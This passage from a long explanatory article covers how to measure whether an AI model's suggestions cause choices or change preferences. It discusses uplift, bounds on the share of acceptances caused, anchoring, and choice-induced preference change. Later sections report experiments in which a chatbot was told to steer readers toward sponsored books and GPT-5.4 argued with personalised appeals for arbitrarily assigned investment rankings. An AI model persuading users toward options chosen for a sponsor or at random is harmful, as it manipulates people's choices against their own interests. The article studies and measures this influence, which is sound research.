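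From the 7% reduction, Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of Spotify's recommendations were already incremental, meaning that they reached people who would not have discovered the content otherwise. The test doesn't support this figure, because Spotify chose the thresholds in advance to meet targets for reducing recommendations without harming listening, and the 7% partly reflects those targets. Suppose 7% of recommendations go to users whose p₀ is above 60%, and another 13% go to users whose p₀ is between 30% and 60%. A threshold of 60% would remove 7% of recommendations, which by the same reasoning would make the incremental share 93%. For the same users and music, a threshold of 30% would remove 20% and make the share 80%.

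The remaining 93% of recommendations can't all be incremental either. Some go to users who might have played the album anyway, such as those with a 25% chance of playing it unprompted. Many others go to users who ignore them, so they have no effect on what those users play.

The result does support the narrower conclusion that the recommendations Spotify removed mattered much less than average. They made up 7.1% of its recommendations, but removing them probably reduced listening to recommended content by less than 1%. To find out how much the remaining recommendations changed listening, Spotify would have to count plays over the same two days in both groups.

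LinkedIn has gone further and chosen marketing messages by predicted uplift. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the company's existing system, which targeted members by how likely they were to respond. In a simulation with public data, the uplift approach left 9–10% of users without any recommendation, while the older approach left out nobody. In an eight-week test on LinkedIn's feed, the new system raised a measure of long-term value by 7.2%, but the interval was wide, from 0.3% to 14.1%. The new system also explored more and allocated budgets differently, so the gain can't be credited to the uplift estimates alone.

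Wei and colleagues also found that the traits that predict a choice may differ from those that predict a change. Removing one set of member data made their model worse at predicting who would buy, but not consistently worse at ranking members by uplift. Radcliffe and Surry had seen the same thing in marketing data. Knowing that someone loves Italian food may help an assistant predict a booking but reveal little about whether its suggestion affects that booking.

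Some of LinkedIn's practical problems would also affect an audit. In an early test, the new system sent fewer messages because it skipped people it predicted would gain nothing. Sending fewer messages put it at a disadvantage when total sales were compared, even if it had chosen recipients better. Members also moved between the test and comparison groups when the groups were defined by changing criteria such as recent activity, so Wei and colleagues fixed each group's membership for the whole test.

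### Subgroups that appear by chance

Comparing groups requires far more users than measuring one average effect, and the results can mislead even when the experiment is sound. If each of the three trattoria groups had 1,000 users seeing the suggestion and 1,000 not seeing it, the 25-point uplift would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the 2-point uplift a margin of about 3. The developer could be confident that the low group responded more than the high group, but not that the high group responded at all.

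Estimates for smaller groups are much less reliable. Suppose a suggestion raises bookings from 45% to 60% for everyone, and an analyst divides the users into 20 subgroups by something irrelevant, such as the last digits of their phone numbers. With 100 users seeing the suggestion and 100 held out in each subgroup, the highest measured uplift would typically be about 28 points and the lowest about 2. That difference is as wide as the gap between the low and high groups in the trattoria table, and it is due entirely to chance.

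Selective reporting makes this worse. A company that wanted to show its assistant only predicts what people want could publish only the subgroup with 2 points, and a critic could publish only the one with 28. The usual safeguards are to name the subgroups before looking at the results, report all of them, and repeat any surprising comparison on new users.

Ordinary logs may help a developer choose which subgroups to test. Lada, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Data for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Application to Recommender Systems*, show that under some assumptions, estimates from non-randomized data can rank users correctly by effect size even when the estimates themselves are wrong. A developer could use its logs to guess that newcomers respond most, then test that one guess in an experiment.

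A group's uplift is an average, so even a precise estimate of it does not give the effect on any one member. The low group's 25-point uplift, like the overall average, could come from different mixes of response types. If Maria is in that group, her score of 0.25 is only the average uplift among people with the same recorded traits.

Maria's score also depends on which traits the developer records. If the uplift is 40 points for the half of the low group who like pasta and 10 points for the other half, the group's average is still 25 points. But if the developer records that Maria likes pasta, the model will give her a score of 0.40 instead of 0.25. Both scores are correct averages, but neither shows whether the suggestion changed her choice on Friday.

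## What share of accepted suggestions was caused by the suggestion?

Before Friday, the developer wants to know how the trattoria suggestion will affect bookings, and an experiment can show that it raises them by 15 percentage points on average. After Friday, someone may want to know whether the suggestion caused a booking that Maria has already made. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) argues that these two questions need different methods. It describes a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court left open whether the highest dose could cause diabetes, but found no proof that the drug had done so in the two women whose cases it examined closely, and Pfizer won.

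The share caused extends the question about Maria to everyone who accepted the suggestion:

share caused = P(Y(0) = 0 | suggestion shown, Y = 1)

This share is the probability that a user who saw the suggestion and booked would not have booked without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in 1999 as the "probability of necessity", and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows what can be learned about it from data. Courts apply a similar "but for" test, asking whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's action.

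### Why a perfect experiment gives only a range

Suppose the developer knows with certainty that 60 of every 100 users book with the suggestion and 45 of every 100 book without it. Let N be the number of persuadables per 100 users. The numbers of the other response types follow from N:

1. The 60 who book with the suggestion are persuadables and sure things, so there are 60 − N sure things.
2. The 45 who book without it are sure things and sleeping dogs, so there are 45 − (60 − N) = N − 15 sleeping dogs.
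3. Everyone else is a lost cause, which leaves 55 − N.

None of these numbers can be negative, so N is at least 15 and at most 55. The share caused is N ÷ 60, which lies between 25% and about 92%. A larger experiment would not narrow this range, because it would only measure the 60% and the 45% again.

For any experiment in which a share p₁ choose the option with the suggestion and p₀ choose it without, the same steps give:

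- lower limit = 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁, or zero if that is negative
- upper limit = (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 100% if that is larger

The share caused is 25% only if there are no sleeping dogs, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. Each sleeping dog cancels one persuadable in the average effect, so the share caused is the sum of the average effect and the proportion of sleeping dogs, divided by the acceptance rate. If 3% of users are sleeping dogs, the share is (15 + 3) ÷ 60, or 30%. If 10% are, it is 42%.

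The experiment must also cover the people whose choices are in question. Tian and Pearl give an invented example of a drug trial in which 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. The trial alone shows that the drug caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among patients given it. Now take 2,000 patients in ordinary use, where half choose the drug. Of the 1,000 who take it, 2 die, and of the 1,000 who don't, 28 die. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The deaths among people who avoided it already account for all 28, so both of the people who took it and died would otherwise have lived, and the drug caused 100% of the deaths among those who took it.

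An experiment that gave suggestions to all users, whether or not they asked, could be just as misleading about the users who do ask. This is another reason to randomize only when the assistant would normally make a suggestion.

### How recorded traits narrow the range

The developer can calculate the limits separately for users with a low, middle or high chance of booking unprompted, then combine them.

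| Group | Book without it | Book with it | Persuadables per 100 users | Share caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 35% | 25 to 35 | 71–100% |
| Middle | 40% | 58% | 18 to 58 | 31–100% |
| High | 85% | 87% | 2 to 15 | 2–17% |
| All users | 45% | 60% | 15 to 36 | 25–60% |

The upper limit falls from 92% to 60%, mainly because of the high group. Without the suggestion, only 15 of every 100 users in that group don't book, so at most 15 can be persuadables. The lower limit stays at 25% because the suggestion raises bookings in every group. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) proves that the same data cannot give a narrower range without further assumptions.

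If the developer knows Maria's group, that group's row applies to her. The suggestion probably caused her booking if she is in the low group, and probably didn't if she is in the high group.

Recorded traits can also show that a treatment caused few of the good outcomes that followed it. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which 464 patients chose to take a drug. Of these, 314 (68%) recovered, compared with 54% of those who didn't take it. But men recovered more often than women with or without the drug, and more of them took it. Among men, 88% recovered with the drug and 98% without it. Since only about 2% of men failed to recover without the drug, it can have caused at most about six of the recoveries among men who took it. Only one woman who took it recovered. The drug can therefore have caused at most about seven of the 314 recoveries, assuming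 that sex is the only confounder.

Data on an intermediate step may also help. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, use the example of Ann, who took aspirin and lost her headache. In a trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that aspirin caused her recovery is between 60% and 100%. If aspirin works only by producing a measurable change in the body, data on that change can lower the upper limit, here to 76%. A developer could use visits to the trattoria's page in the same way, but only if the suggestion affects bookings solely by getting people to open that page.

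### Are there any sleeping dogs?

People sometimes reject an option because someone is pushing it, which psychologists call reactance. One mobile phone company's retention campaign raised the share of customers leaving from 9% to 10%, so it must have driven away at least one customer in every 100. An assistant's restaurant suggestion is less annoying than a sales call, but users might react badly if they suspect that the restaurant paid for the suggestion.

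A suggestion can also put people off without annoying them. If the assistant mentions that the trattoria has live music on Fridays, some people will book because of the music, and others who were about to book will look for somewhere quieter. Assuming that a suggestion never puts anyone off is therefore less safe when the suggestion gives people more information.

Sleeping dogs, users who would choose an option only if it isn't suggested, can make the average effect a very poor guide to the share of acceptances that suggestions caused. In an example from Zhang, Wang and Miao, adapted here to restaurants, half the users are newcomers and half are regulars.

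| | Book without the suggestion | Book with it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 10% | 40% |
| Regulars | 80% | 10% |
| All users | 45% | 25% |

The suggestion lowers bookings by 20 points, so the overall figures give a lower limit of zero for the share of bookings it caused. But 40 of every 100 newcomers who see it book, and at least 30 of those 40 would not have booked otherwise. Among regulars who see it, 10 of every 100 book. The suggestion therefore caused at least 30 of these 50 bookings, or 60%, even though it prevented many more bookings than it caused.

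Data can reveal sleeping dogs, as in this example, but can't rule them out. A developer who reports that suggestions caused 25% of acceptances is therefore relying on a judgement about how people respond to suggestions.

### Allowing for sampling error

In practice, the developer only has estimates of the booking rates. With 1,000 users seeing the suggestion and 1,000 held out, the range of 25% to 92% widens to about 20% to 97%. Zhang, Wang and Miao show how to calculate such intervals when there are many recorded traits:

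1. They use part of the data to model each person's chance of the outcome with and without the treatment.
2. They use the rest to estimate the lower and upper limits, then swap the parts and average the results.
3. They extend the range at both ends to allow for sampling error. Since the true share can't be near both limits at once when they are far apart, a margin of about 1.64 standard errors is enough, instead of the usual 1.96.

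This method has trouble with groups in which the treatment does almost nothing. The lower limit counts a group's effect as zero if it is negative, so when the true effect is zero, random errors can push the limit up but never down. Zhang, Wang and Miao therefore have to assume that few people are in such groups. That may be a poor assumption for assistants, which make many suggestions to people who would have done the same thing anyway.

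They also simulated data in which some people responded like sleeping dogs. Standard 95% intervals that assume no one responds this way almost never contained the true share, while the new intervals contained it at least 95% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and Miao then applied the method to a trial with 233 surgical patients, who gargled with licorice or sugar water to prevent a sore throat from a breathing tube. They estimate that licorice would have prevented at least 73% of the sore throats that patients in the sugar water group had an hour and a half after reaching the recovery room, or at least 58% after allowing for sampling error. Using patients' traits raised the lower limits slightly, which may mean that licorice made a few patients worse, but the differences could be due to chance.

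### When the rate doubles

If a suggestion more than doubles the rate at which people choose something, the lower limit on the share of acceptances it caused is above 50%. Some American courts use a similar doubling test to decide whether a product "more likely than not" caused a person's illness. In litigation over silicone breast implants in 2004, a federal court in California required evidence that the implants at least doubled the risk.

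A doubled risk is enough to put the probability of causation above 50%, but a smaller increase does not prove that the probability is below 50%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) credits Robins and Greenland with pointing this out in 1989. The trattoria suggestion raises bookings by only a third, but the share it caused could still be as high as 92%, or 60% using the three groups. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must rule when the best evidence puts the probability between 40% and 80%.

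The chatbot that tried to sell books passes the test. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing the chatbot to persuade readers raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% under placement alone to 61.2%. Tian and Pearl's formula then gives a lower limit of 1 − 26.8 ÷ 61.2, or 56%, a figure Salvi and colleagues do not report. At least 56% of the readers who chose a sponsored book under persuasion would therefore not have chosen one under placement alone. With about 400 readers in each group, the lower limit could be as low as about 48% because of sampling error. The upper limit is 100%.

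The outcome in this calculation is whether a reader chose any sponsored book. If the chatbot persuaded a reader to switch from one sponsored book to another, that reader's choice counts as unchanged.

Working out what people would have chosen instead is even harder. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) covers outcomes with more than two levels, such as no, low or high income after a job-training program. If training never lowered anyone's income, the paper's data imply that 17% of the trainees with high incomes would have earned less without it. But the share who would have earned nothing could be anywhere from 0% to 17%. Similarly, a developer might know exactly how many trattoria bookings the suggestion caused, but not how many of those diners would otherwise have gone to the noodle bar.

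### Does it make sense to ask what one person would have done?

Some statisticians object to basing decisions on what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach to medicine "dangerously misguided". They are responding to Mueller and Pearl, who want doctors to consider how many patients a treatment saves and how many it kills, not just the difference.

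In one of Mueller and Pearl's examples, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% without it. By adding data on men who chose whether to take it, they calculate that the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Dawid and Senn point out that a doctor who considers killing a patient three times as bad as failing to save one would withhold the drug, so only 21% of the men would survive instead of 49%. They also doubt that trial participants and patients who choose for themselves are ever similar enough for this calculation.

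Mueller and Pearl argue that researchers can learn what to look for from the separate figures. If a test could identify the 21% of men whom the drug would kill, doctors could give the drug to everyone else, and 70% of all the men would survive. Dawid and Senn reply that ordinary decision theory would use such a test too. That is true once the test exists, but researchers who know only the average effect have no reason to look for one.

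Sawant and Stensrud (2025) also object, in *Counterfactual Harm*, that choosing whichever treatment helps more people than it harms can produce circular rankings. In their invented tuberculosis example, this rule ranks strong antibiotics at least as high as no treatment, and weak antibiotics at least as high as strong ones, but at least two-thirds of patients would be better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The rule is based only on how many people do better or worse, not on how much better or worse they do.

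In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend decisions that take account of what would have happened otherwise. They prove that such decisions can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if people rank whole situations, including the outcomes that didn't happen. They accept that rankings can be circular when the standard of comparison changes with the available options, but they describe another way of ranking options that avoids this.

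Koch and colleagues also answer an objection from Gelman and Mikhaeil, who showed that a rule of this kind could favor a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death over one with a one-in-seven chance. They apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to require bail. If the outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge might reasonably release defendants without bail because harm the state causes seems worse than harm it fails to prevent.

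This dispute concerns decisions about what to do next, and for most such decisions about an assistant, the average effect is enough. A restaurant deciding whether to pay for suggestions needs to know that it gains 15 bookings per 100 users, but not how many persuadables and sleeping dogs produce that gain. The share caused is useful for judging choices that people have already made, as when a user complains that an assistant talked her into a purchase. Dawid himself accepts counterfactuals for that purpose, writing with his colleagues that there is currently no alternative to them for studying the causes of an effect that has already occurred.

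They add that the question must specify what would have happened instead. Ann could have taken no aspirin, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. An event can also have several causes, so the probabilities that each one caused it can add up to more than 100%. If Maria would have stayed home had either the assistant's suggestion or a friend's praise of the trattoria been missing, each of them caused her booking. An assistant company and a review site could therefore both correctly claim to have caused 60% of the same bookings.

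The share also depends on how much of Friday we hold fixed when we imagine it without the suggestion. Suppose Maria's choice depends partly on luck, such as whether she passes the trattoria on her way home. If her luck would have been the same without the suggestion, and the suggestion never puts anyone off, the share caused is 25%. Dawid and Musio also describe models in which luck is drawn afresh in the imagined world. Such a model gives 44% from the three groups' booking rates alone. But it would also count some bookings as caused by a suggestion that nobody read, because some people who booked would have had worse luck the second time. Holding luck fixed seems more sensible here, though Dawid and Musio call the choice "a matter of imagination rather than science". Both figures fall within the range of 25% to 60%.

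## Did the suggestion change what the person wants, or only what they picked?

Even if the suggestion caused Maria's booking on Friday, it may not have changed her tastes. Suppose her enjoyment of dinner would be 7 out of 10 at the trattoria and 6 at the noodle bar. If getting a table at the trattoria takes half an hour of phoning, she may settle for noodles until the assistant offers to book. If she wrongly believes the trattoria has nothing for vegetarians, the assistant can correct her by describing the menu. If she has forgotten the trattoria exists, mentioning it may be enough to make her choose it. In each case, the suggestion changes where she eats but not how much she would enjoy either restaurant.

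A preference shift would be a lasting change in the 7 or the 6. To look for one, the developer could wait a few weeks, switch the assistant off, and give the people who got the suggestion and the people in the holdout the same facts about the same restaurants. If the first group still leaned more towards the trattoria, differences in effort or information about the menu could not explain it, but experience could, because the suggestion led some people to eat there. Someone who finds she likes the trattoria's ravioli may have learned about a taste she already had, or the dinners may have given her a new one.

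### Preferences that form when someone asks

All this assumes that Maria has a 7 and a 6 in her head before anyone asks. Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s gave reason to doubt this kind of assumption. Many participants chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, but put a higher price on the long shot. If people look up a stored preference, choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so the way of asking affects the result.

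In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a pattern they called "coherent arbitrariness". They asked people whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more. But people still tended to offer more for the better of two similar products, so their offers made sense relative to one another even though the overall level was arbitrary.

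A newcomer who has never heard of the trattoria may therefore have no preference about it for a suggestion to change, while a regular probably has one. An experiment compares the answers of the newcomer's group with those of a similar group that got no suggestion, so researchers don't need to establish what she "really" wanted beforehand. But the result may depend on how they asked.

### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

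Ratings are the easiest thing to ask people for, but many recommenders show a predicted rating next to each item. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) summarizes a 2003 study in which Cosley and colleagues had people rate films they had already rated. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

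Those people were remembering films, and may have used the number to help them remember. Adomavicius and colleagues instead tested people who had just watched something for the first time. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Most also saw a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars.

| When and how people saw the prediction | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
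|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system still under development | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22.

The predicted rating had about as much effect when people saw it after the episode as when they saw it before, even though it could no longer change how they experienced the show. It probably influenced them while they were choosing a rating. Someone who isn't sure whether a mildly funny half hour deserves three stars or three and a half may go with the prediction, without enjoying the show any more or wanting to see another episode.

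The prediction from the unfinished system had no statistically significant effect. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people consider how reliable the source seems and are not simply drawn to any number they see. Older anchoring experiments had found that even numbers from a wheel of fortune swayed people. But each group had only about 30 people, so chance could easily explain the difference between the gaps of 0.70 and 0.25.

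Their second experiment used a real recommender to predict how 197 people would rate a show they hadn't seen. Some people saw the actual prediction, some saw a figure 1.5 stars higher or lower, and some saw no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised figure rated the show 0.40 stars above the actual prediction, and those who saw the lowered figure rated it 0.12 below. Ratings averaged 0.13 stars above the actual prediction among people who saw it, and 0.14 above among those who saw none. A three-star difference in the figure shown thus moved ratings by about half a star. A third experiment used jokes and varied the size of the alteration. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), the journal version, reports that the effect grew in proportion to the alteration.

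Developers often check a recommender's accuracy against its users' ratings, so a recommender that shows users its predictions before they rate items can look more accurate than it is.

### Money, later choices and disclosure

Willingness to pay is a stricter measure than a rating if people have to buy at the price they name, because a careless answer can then cost them money. It measures how much someone values an option at that moment. A talk summary from the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, reports that willingness to pay also shifts in the direction of the recommendation. But people can anchor on a price as easily as on a star rating, as the social security number experiment showed, so a higher offer today doesn't prove that the person will still value the option more next month. Salvi and colleagues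 used a cruder version of this measure when they offered readers a dollar in place of the book.

Later choices made without the assistant show whether an effect lasts, but not why. Maria may return to the trattoria because she now prefers it, because she remembers it, or because she knows where to park. One way to separate these explanations is to look at options the assistant never suggested. If a paragraph about hand-pulled noodles has given someone a new taste for them, she should also choose them at other restaurants, where she has no habits.

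In *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023) propose a way to estimate from a recommender's logs how recommending one item changes the chance that a user will like another. They divide the logs into short periods, since both recommendations and tastes vary over time. Within each period, they match users who had already been recommended the first item with similar users who hadn't. This avoids an experiment for every pair of items, but it works only if the matched users are alike in every way that matters. The likes they count are also reactions to the system's own recommendations rather than unassisted choices.

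The remaining measure is to tell people exactly what influenced them and let them choose again. This detects choices that depended on not knowing about the influence, as with the readers who gave up their book after Salvi and colleagues told them which titles were sponsored. Someone who keeps her choice may have held that preference all along, but she may also have acquired it from the suggestion or not care enough to switch. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites experiments in which people were still persuaded after learning that a message was personalized, that an AI had written it, or that a writing assistant was biased.

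People's explanations of their own preferences can be unreliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. Participants later ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but it had no detectable effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the email would take. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Participants were wrong about urgency, but they knew that effort mattered and ranked it almost as high (average ranks of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort).

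### How far people move towards advice

When researchers have an answer from before the advice and another from after it, they often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If Maria thinks a fair price for the trattoria's tasting menu is $40, the assistant tells her $60, and she settles on $45, the weight she gave the advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula is undefined if she agreed with the advice from the start. It also counts any change she would have made on second thought, without the advice, as an effect of the advice.

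The television experiments allow a similar calculation without an initial answer. Dividing the gap between two groups' ratings by the gap between the predictions they saw gives 0.70 ÷ 3, or 0.23, for the sitcom and 0.17 for the real recommender.

Rahman and colleagues adapted the measure to a conversation with a language model. They asked 240 Americans with some experience of investing to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers chose real companies that a reasonable person could rank in any order, and hid their names. Each participant then talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible rankings. The software rotated through the six rankings regardless of what participants thought. After the conversation, participants ranked the companies again.

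For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values. It might tell someone that they would rather own something that lasts than chase a quick profit. This tailoring did not change the recommended ranking or the evidence about the companies. The researchers separately varied whether the AI matched its style to the participant's personality, and this matching had no clear effect.

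They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company had moved. If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the AI argues for A, B, C, then A and B are each one place off and the distance is 2. If she ends with A, B, C, the distance falls to 0 and she has closed all of the gap. Someone who starts with C, B, A is at a distance of 4 and closes half of the gap by moving to B, A, C.

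| | Impersonal arguments | Arguments tied to the participant's life |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average share of the gap closed, among people who began with a different ranking | 36% | 58% |
| Feeling of having been influenced, from 1 to 7 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Nobody ranked the companies twice without talking to the AI, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their ranking anyway. It can still show that the conversations had an effect, because the average distance between participants' rankings and the AI's fell from 2.65 to about 1.4. The AI's ranking was unrelated to the participant's own, so random changes of mind would not have reduced that distance on average.

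It is less clear whether the conversations changed what people wanted. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. After the conversation, these ratings had shifted by about 27 points in favor of the AI's top choice over its bottom one, whether or not the arguments were personal. The personal arguments changed how people ordered the companies but had no detectable effect on how strongly they favored the AI's choices, although the data can't rule out a difference of up to about 10 points. This may be because a small change of mind is enough to reorder three companies that someone likes about equally.

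The personal arguments also didn't help people find the ranking that suited them best. The AI could present any of the six rankings as a good fit for the same person, and it argued for the one the software assigned. Participants who heard these arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Rahman and colleagues measured people's values only before the conversation. Participants made their second ranking immediately afterwards, with the transcript still on the screen and no money at stake. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can change people's stated rankings, but not that the changes last.

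### Choices reveal preferences as well as changing them

A suggestion that changes only Friday's choice could change preferences later, if people come to like things because they chose them. Psychologists have believed this since an experiment by Jack Brehm in 1956. In the usual version, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to move up and the rejected one down, which psychologists call spreading. The standard explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about rejecting something good and reduce the discomfort by changing their opinions.

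Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. An invented example with 100 people and 15 restaurants shows how:

1. Everyone ranks the trattoria 7th and the noodle bar 9th, so the trattoria is two places ahead. These rankings are only a rough guide to what people like.
2. Asked to choose between the two, 75 people pick the trattoria and 25 pick the noodle bar. In real experiments of this type, about a quarter of people choose the item they had ranked lower.
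3. Everyone ranks the restaurants again. Preferences haven't changed, and the trattoria is still two places ahead on average. But the people who chose it are mostly those who had liked it more all along. They put it three places ahead, and the people who chose the noodle bar put the noodle bar one place ahead. The average is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.
4. Relative to its rival, the chosen restaurant has gained one place among the 75 people and three places among the 25. The average gain is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 places.

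An experimenter would see a spread of 1.5 places and conclude that choosing had changed people's preferences.

The same mistake can occur without any rankings. Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds choose between A and B, two of three stickers they seemed to like equally. The children who picked A then chose between B and the third sticker, C. Only 37% took B, apparently because rejecting it had made them like it less. But Chen and Risen point out that a child who picks A over B probably has one of three orders of preference: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. B ranks above C in only one of them, so about 33% of the children should take B even if their preferences never change.

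Chen and Risen separated the two explanations by varying when people chose. One group of students ranked art prints, chose between two of them, and ranked the prints again. A second group ranked the prints twice and then made the same kind of choice. Spreading also appeared in the second group, although their choice came too late to affect either ranking. Only the additional spreading in the first group could be an effect of choosing.

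Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that spreading must occur under a few mild assumptions. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) shows that the proof is wrong as stated, though it can be repaired for a particular case. The restaurant example assumes that the trattoria's average lead stays at two places. If the first ranking had exaggerated that lead, the lead would shrink in the second ranking, and the spread could be smaller or disappear.

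Other evidence suggests that choices do change preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi note that spreading occurs even when people don't know which item they are picking, so the choice can't reveal what they like. Johansson and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion using "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly swap the option someone chose for the one they rejected, often without the person noticing. Choosing probably changes preferences somewhat, but the spread in the original experiments doesn't show by how much.

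A developer could easily make the same error with an assistant. Suppose the assistant asks users to rate the trattoria, suggests it, and later asks them to rate it again, and the developer compares the two ratings only for users who booked. Those users will tend to be the ones who liked the place more than their first rating showed, so their ratings may rise even if the suggestion changed nobody's preferences. The developer should instead compare everyone who got the suggestion, including people who ignored it, with everyone in the holdout.

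### Asking first can change the answer

A before-and-after measure requires asking a question before the suggestion, and the question itself may influence the person. Asking Maria to rate the trattoria reminds her that it exists, much as a suggestion would. It may also make her less open to a suggestion, because she has already stated an opinion.

The psychologist Richard Solomon described a way to measure this in 1949. In the restaurant case, the developer would randomly assign users to four groups, so that half of those who get the suggestion and half of those who don't first rate the trattoria. Invented results might look like this:

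| | Book without the suggestion | Book with it | Effect of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who were not asked first | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Users who rated the trattoria first | 52% | 61% | 9 points |

Here, the question alone raises bookings by 7 points and reduces the effect of the suggestion from 15 points to 9. The 15-point effect is the relevant one for ordinary use, where nobody asks users to rate a restaurant before suggesting it. A developer who asked everyone first would report 9 points and couldn't tell that asking had reduced the effect. However, the design would need about 2,100 users in each of the four groups to detect a 6-point difference between the two effects with 80% power.

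Rahman and colleagues asked all their participants for a ranking first and displayed it beside the AI's ranking throughout the conversation. This may have made some people defend their original answer and others more aware of the disagreement, so the AI might have more or less influence on people who haven't given a ranking first. Adomavicius and colleagues avoided this problem by asking viewers to rate the episode only once, at the end, but this meant they could only compare groups, not measure how much any one viewer's opinion had changed.

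## How can a change in the user be separated from a better-informed assistant?

Suppose users accept 30% of an assistant's restaurant suggestions in January and 50% in July. The assistant may have learned what they like, or they may have come to like what it suggests. Comparing them with a random group that got no suggestions during those six months would measure only the combined effect, because the assistant was recording users' reactions during the same months that they received its suggestions.

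### Effects that fade or grow

Software companies first encountered a simpler version of this problem, where users change but the product doesn't adapt to them. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com home page. For a random group of visitors, Microsoft replaced a button that opened the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking in confusion until they learned what the new button did. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying more users.

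A novelty effect fades as people get used to something. The opposite, which Sadeghi and colleagues call a primacy effect, occurs when people take time to adopt a feature. Either could happen with an assistant. Users might follow its first few suggestions out of curiosity, or ignore them until a friend has a good dinner by following one.

Plotting the effect against the number of days each person has used the feature can mislead, because those with the most days are the keenest users. Sadeghi and colleagues instead compare how much each whole group changes:

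learning = (treated group later − treated group at first) − (holdout later − holdout at first)

If bookings rise from 48% to 60% among users who get suggestions and stay at 40% in the holdout, the gap between the groups has grown by 12 percentage points. In another Microsoft experiment, an app showed people a page about what was new after an update. They viewed 5.1% fewer of its regular pages in the first three days, but by the third week the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

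This method needs only two groups, but it counts any change in the effect over time as learning by users, even if the season caused it. For example, a suggestion for a restaurant with a garden might work better in July than in January.

### Comparing long-term users with one-day users

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether the ads people saw made them more or less willing to click on later ads. According to *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), an ordinary long experiment was not enough. Changes in users' habits were often much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads, and that effect varied with the season and other updates to the system. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

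Their first solution was to add a period after the experiment in which both groups got the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. But the team had to wait until the end of the experiment, often several months, to learn anything. To follow the change as it happened, they added a second group:

1. One group gets the new version of the system every day, typically for about three months.
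2. Each day, the software draws a fresh random group from a large pool of users who normally get the old version, and gives them the new version for that day only.
3. The team compares the two groups' behavior on that day.

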